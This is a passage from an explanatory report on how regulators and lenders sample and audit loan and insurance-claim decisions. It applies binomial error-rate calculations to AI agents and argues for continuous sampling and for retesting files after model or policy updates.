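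Much of the disagreement goes away if the tester separates wrong decisions from unequal outcomes. If the system wrongly denies one group more often, those denials are errors under the policy itself, so even someone who rejects disparate impact as a test of fairness has reason to count them. The same is true when a decision changes with the applicant's name. The remaining dispute is about gaps between groups that persist when the system follows the policy correctly, such as those the 12-month rule on freelance income would cause.

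Those gaps are better evidence about the policy than about the system, so a lender should report them separately from accuracy. It can then investigate whether the rule is justified. If applicants with five months of freelance income repay as reliably as those with 12, the rule turns away good borrowers, and more of them from one group than the other. If applicants with five months default much more often, the lender has a business reason for the rule, though it should still check whether requiring a shorter income history would work nearly as well.

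## How many files regulators and auditors examine

Regulators checked the decisions of lenders and insurers long before AI agents existed, mostly by reading a sample of finished files. Some of their rules set the number of files to read, and a few set the error rate at which a firm fails the examination, but most of the newer rules for AI set neither.

### Claims: a sample and a tolerance

State insurance departments carry out market conduct examinations, in which examiners read an insurer's files and count violations. The examiners usually follow a handbook from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of US state insurance regulators. The handbook's benchmark error rate is 7% for claims and 10% for most other practices. Currin Compliance's *Landmark North Carolina Market Conduct Exam Results in $3.4M UnitedHealthcare Fine* reports that North Carolina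 used 7% for claims in its examination of UnitedHealthcare and allowed no errors in handling members' grievances.

Examiners apply a tolerance because they are looking for recurring problems. NCOIL's *Market Conduct Surveillance Model Law* (2025), a template for state legislatures, directs them to focus on an insurer's general business practices rather than on infrequent or unintentional random errors that don't harm consumers.

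CAR runs a shared pool for vehicle insurance in Massachusetts and every two years audits the companies that handle the pool's claims. Under its *Commercial Claims Performance Standards* (2026), it draws 220 claims at random, 55 for each of four types of coverage, and penalises a company if fewer than 80% of its claims on the pool's policies comply with the standards. A breach counts as major if it affects how the company handled the claim and may be causing overpayments. This definition protects the pool's money, but it leaves out errors that only underpay customers.

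California also examined 220 claims when it investigated State Farm General's response to the January 2025 Los Angeles fires. The California Department of Insurance's *Accusation, Order to Show Cause, Notice of Penalties, Notice of Hearing* (2026) alleges 398 violations in 114 of them (52%). Many concern procedure rather than payments. The allegations include 79 failures to give written notice that the company needed more time and 20 unreasonably low settlement offers. The sample had 70 closed claims, 70 open claims, 70 smoke and ash claims and 10 with complaints to the company. These fixed proportions probably differ from those among all fire claims, so 52% isn't an estimate of the violation rate for all of them.

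### What 220 files can detect

If a company's true error rate is e and the auditors allow at most t errors in n randomly drawn claims, then

chance of passing = sum, for k from 0 to t, of C(n, k) × e^k × (1 − e)^(n − k)

CAR's 80% mark would allow 44 errors if it applied to all 220 claims, but the penalty depends only on the pool's claims, so the actual test uses fewer claims. A 7% tolerance would allow 15 errors in 220 claims, or 3 in the 55 claims for one type of coverage. The table combines the 7% and the 220 for illustration, though they come from different examinations.

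| True error rate | Passes 80% mark, 220 claims | Passes 7% tolerance, 220 claims | Passes 7% tolerance, 55 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | over 99% | over 99% | 92% |
| 5% | over 99% | 91% | 70% |
| 7% | over 99% | 53% | 46% |
| 10% | over 99% | 7% | 19% |
| 15% | 98% | under 1% | 3% |
| 20% | 54% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 25% | 5% | under 1% | under 1% |

The 7% tolerance separates a company with a 5% error rate from one with a 10% rate fairly well with 220 claims, but not with 55, when the better company fails 30% of the time and the worse one passes 19% of the time. The 80% mark mainly catches companies that get about a quarter of their claims wrong.

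A pass also doesn't show that the company's true error rate is within the tolerance. If examiners find 15 errors in 220 claims, the observed rate is 6.8%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 4% to 11%.

### Mortgages: a tenth of the loans, or a margin of two points

Fannie Mae requires the lenders that sell it mortgages to check a random sample of their loans at least monthly, reading each file in full. Under Fannie Mae's *Lender Post-Closing Quality Control Review Process* (2026), lenders can either review 10% of their loans or draw a statistical sample with 95% confidence and 2% precision, based on six months of loans.

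Under the statistical option, a lender that expects defects in 5% of its loans and wants a margin of 2 points would review about 456 files (3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02²), or fewer after adjusting for the limited number of loans. Over six months, a lender that makes 10,000 loans a month would review 6,000 files under the 10% option and about 450 under the statistical one. For a lender that makes 100 loans a month, the totals would be 60 and about 260. At this defect rate and margin, the 10% option requires fewer files for any lender making fewer than about 680 loans a month.

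Small lenders can therefore take the easy option of reviewing only a few files, but this gives them little information about their defect rate. If a lender finds three defects in 60 files, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 14%.

Fannie Mae's *Lender Quality Control Programs, Plans, and Processes* (2025) tells each lender to choose its own target defect rate, "as reasonably low as possible", and to compare its actual defect rate with that target every quarter. Fannie Mae may suggest a different target.

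These rules require the samples to include loans from every underwriting method, including manual underwriting and each automated system. A mortgage that an AI agent helped approve would therefore be eligible for sampling like any other. But the post-closing sample contains only loans that the lender made, so it can reveal false approvals but not false denials.

### Fair lending: similar files side by side

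Examiners look at denials when they check for discrimination. The interagency fair lending procedures, as printed in the August 2025 examination manual of the FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, have them compare denied applicants from a protected group with approved applicants from a control group. The number of files depends on how many there are:

| Denials in the protected group | Denials to review | Approvals in the control group | Approvals to review |
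|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 50 | All | 20 to 50 | 20 to 50 |
| 51 to 150 | 51 to 100 | 51 to 250 | 51 to 125 |
| Over 150 | 75 to 150 | Over 250 | 100 to 300 |

The maximum number of approvals is also five times the number of denials under review. Examiners choose a number within each range based on the risk they have identified, then select individual files "judgmentally".

Examiners concentrate on marginal files, where the lender could have either approved or denied the loan. In one of the manual's examples, an applicant has a debt ratio of 50% against a guideline of 36%, but the lender could lower the ratio by counting part-time earnings it had excluded. The $20,000 loan is similar, since the applicant would qualify if the lender counted her freelance income. An examiner would look for approved applicants from the control group whose short freelance history the lender had overlooked.

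These samples are far too small to measure a gap of a few percentage points between groups, but a few pairs of similar files with different outcomes can be enough for an examiner to start an inquiry and ask the lender to explain the differences.

### Medicare denials

The best sample of health insurance denials came from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). Its report *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* randomly sampled 250 denials of advance approval and 250 denials of payment from one week in June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every case file, and physicians examined the medical records in some. After removing ineligible cases, the reviewers had 247 denials of advance approval and 183 denials of payment left, as Pandya notes.

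*OIG Medicare Advantage coverage denials raise health care access concerns* (AHA, 2022) reports that 13% of denied requests for advance approval met Medicare's coverage rules, and that 18% of denied payments met both those rules and the insurers' billing rules. If we treat the reviewed denials as simple random samples, the intervals are about 9% to 18% and 13% to 24%. Both are far narrower than the 88-point range we get for 2023 from appeals alone, because the samples didn't depend on which patients appealed.

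The 250 denials came from 15 insurers, or about 17 each, which is too few to rank the insurers. The study also doesn't measure false approvals.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, audits individual plans with smaller samples. CMS's *Program Audit Protocol and Data Request* uses ten cases from each of six tables of a plan's records, 60 in all, to check that the data are accurate. An older CMS protocol, *Part C Organization Determinations, Appeals, and Grievances (ODAG)* from 2013, included a targeted sample of 30 cases: ten approvals, ten approvals after the plan reconsidered, and ten cases in which an outside reviewer had overruled the plan.

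Audits that examine few cases can still cover plans with many members. CMS expected its 2024 audits to cover plans serving about 88% of Medicare Advantage members. Sample size is also negotiated. Some commenters objected when CMS proposed stating a minimum number of cases instead of a maximum.

### Random files and risky files

Fannie Mae requires both a random sample and a discretionary sample, and keeps them separate. The defect rate comes from the random sample. The discretionary sample is used to find problems, for example among loans on which the borrower soon stopped paying, and it cannot replace the random sample.

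Suppose 5% of a lender's applications depend on freelance income. Its AI agent wrongly decides 10% of those and makes no other mistakes, so its overall error rate is 0.5%. A random sample of 59 files has only a 26% chance of including at least one mistake (1 − 0.995^59). If the lender draws the 59 files from the freelance applications, the chance is 99.8% (1 − 0.9^59). But that sample's error rate would be around 10%, twenty times the overall rate.

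A lender that doesn't know where its agent makes mistakes can't target the right files, which is another reason to keep drawing some at random.

### What the rules ask of AI systems

US insurance regulators have so far concentrated on how insurers manage AI. In its model bulletin of December 2023, the NAIC expects insurers to have a written programme for governing their AI systems, including ways to test them. *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that 23 states and Washington, DC had adopted the bulletin by early 2026. The AI Systems Tool, which the NAIC is piloting, gives examiners a standard way to review an insurer's AI governance. The NAIC is now broadening the pilot, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*. It has also set up a group to modernise market conduct regulation, according to Mitchell Williams.

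Connecticut's proposal addresses decisions more directly. It would require ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and a way to halt actions the insurer hasn't authorised (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). The state had already introduced rules in September for AI in its own employee health plans, which have more than 270,000 members (Udoma, 2026, *CT regulates the use of AI in state health plans*).

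Banks can start with the 2011 guidance on model risk from the Federal Reserve and the OCC, another bank regulator. It calls for having people independent of the model's developers validate the model, monitoring it continually, and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. The guidance predates language-model agents, so a bank would need to check which later guidance applies to those agents.

Some states require a person to make certain decisions. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny care as not medically necessary. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) covers state and federal protections.

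The EU's AI Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness, or if they assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. The $20,000 loan would fall under these rules in Europe, but the dishwasher claim wouldn't. Providers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, declare it, and design the system so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest, so the date that applies to a lender depends on the amended text.

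| Rule | Number of cases | Accuracy level |
|---|---|---|
| NAIC model bulletin and evaluation tool | None | None |
| Connecticut's proposal | None in the published summary | None in the published summary |
| 2011 US guidance on model risk | None | None |
| California's law on health denials | None | None |
| EU AI Act | None | The provider declares its own |
| Fannie Mae's quality control, for any underwriting method | 10%, or a 2-point margin | The lender sets its own target |

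The most specific numerical rule for an AI lending decision is therefore an older one that wasn't written for agents.

Decisions still need to be tested when a human is required to make them. Suppose a system wrongly recommends denial for 5% of requests. If physicians catch 60% of those mistakes, 2% of requests still end in a wrong denial. If they catch 10%, the figure is 4.5%. Signatures on denials don't show how many mistakes physicians catch, but an insurer can measure this by attaching wrong recommendations to some of the known-answer files it uses to test its reviewers.

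### Should software meet the standard for people?

One view is that AI decisions should be checked with the same sample sizes and error tolerances as decisions by human staff. A wrong denial harms the applicant equally whether a person or an AI made it. A common standard also lets a lender compare its AI agent with the underwriters the agent might replace, and a stricter standard for AI could lead lenders to keep a human process that produces more errors.

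The opposing view is that AI decisions need larger samples, taken continuously, because software repeats its mistakes. Underwriters have different blind spots, so one person's mistake affects only that person's files, but an agent that misapplies the 12-month rule does so for every applicant.

The argument for *larger* samples is weaker than it sounds. Random selection makes the pass probabilities above valid whether the mistakes have one cause or a hundred. If 3% of decisions are wrong, 220 random files will almost certainly include at least one mistake in either case. (Repetition does cause trouble for constructed cases, because a tester chooses which situations to include.)

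People and companies also repeat mistakes. Florida examiners found that one insurer had used a statement that didn't comply with state law in 148 of 241 claims, according to Insurance Journal (2025). An examiner would usually find an error that common in the first few files.

The serious problem is an error that is rare in the whole portfolio but regular within one kind of file. The agent in the freelance example gets 0.5% of decisions wrong, so a random sample of 220 files has a 33% chance (0.995^220) of containing none of its mistakes. If one or two appear, the lender still passes easily under a 7% tolerance. If the lender receives 100,000 applications a year, 500 people get wrong decisions for the same reason.

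Tolerating a few errors makes sense when each one is probably a slip. An error by software is a reason to search for others like it. This takes little work, because the lender can pull every file with the same feature, or change one fact in the original file and run it again. So the lender could keep the same random sample and pass mark for people and software, but investigate every error the software makes, even when the software passes.

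The case for *ongoing* sampling is much stronger, because all of an AI agent's decisions can get worse on the same day. If an update raises the error rate from 3% to 10% at a lender that decides 2,000 applications a month, the lender makes 140 more wrong decisions each month. An audit every two years might not find the problem until the update had caused more than 3,000 wrong decisions.

A random sample of 100 files each month would reveal the rise in the error rate sooner. If the lender investigates whenever a sample contains eight or more errors, it has a 79% chance of noticing the rise in the first month and 96% by the end of the second. While the true rate stays at 3%, the chance of a false alarm is about 1% each month, which works out to roughly one every eight years. Early detection also depends on reviewing the files promptly. Fannie Mae allows 90 days to select files, review them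 and report the results, which in this example would mean about 420 additional mistakes.

### What an update does to old results

When a lender changes models, its old scores no longer apply, but it can test the new model on the same files if its policy hasn't changed. "Deny" is still the correct decision on the $20,000 loan, for example. The lender should compare the two models file by file. Suppose both get 180 of 200 files right, but the new model corrects 12 of the old one's 20 mistakes and makes 12 new ones. The lender's list of known weaknesses is now mostly wrong, and so are any extra checks based on it.

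The same applies to changes in the agent's instructions, its document-reading software or the way it searches the policy. The lender should record the version of each with every decision, or an auditor won't know which version of the system made the decisions in a sample. Once developers have adjusted the agent to do well on a set of files, the lender can't keep reusing them and needs new ones.

When a lender changes its policy, the tester has to work out the reference decision again for every file. If the lender raises its debt limit from 40% to 45%, the correct decision on the $20,000 loan changes from "deny" to "approve", since the ratio is 44.6%, and an agent that still denies the loan is wrong. The tester then has to concentrate on files with ratios between the old and new limits. If 4% of applications fall in that range, 200 random files will include only about eight of them, too few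 to show whether the agent has adopted the new limit.

Examination schedules suit firms that change slowly. NCOIL's model law allows a comprehensive examination at most once every three years. The fair lending procedures let examiners rely on a lender's own review of its decisions if the review is sound and the decisions are no more than two years old. Examiners first check 10% of the files, up to 50 per group. Two years may be reasonable for a stable team of underwriters, but an AI agent's model could be replaced several times in that period, and a review of the first model's decisions would be weak evidence about the current one.
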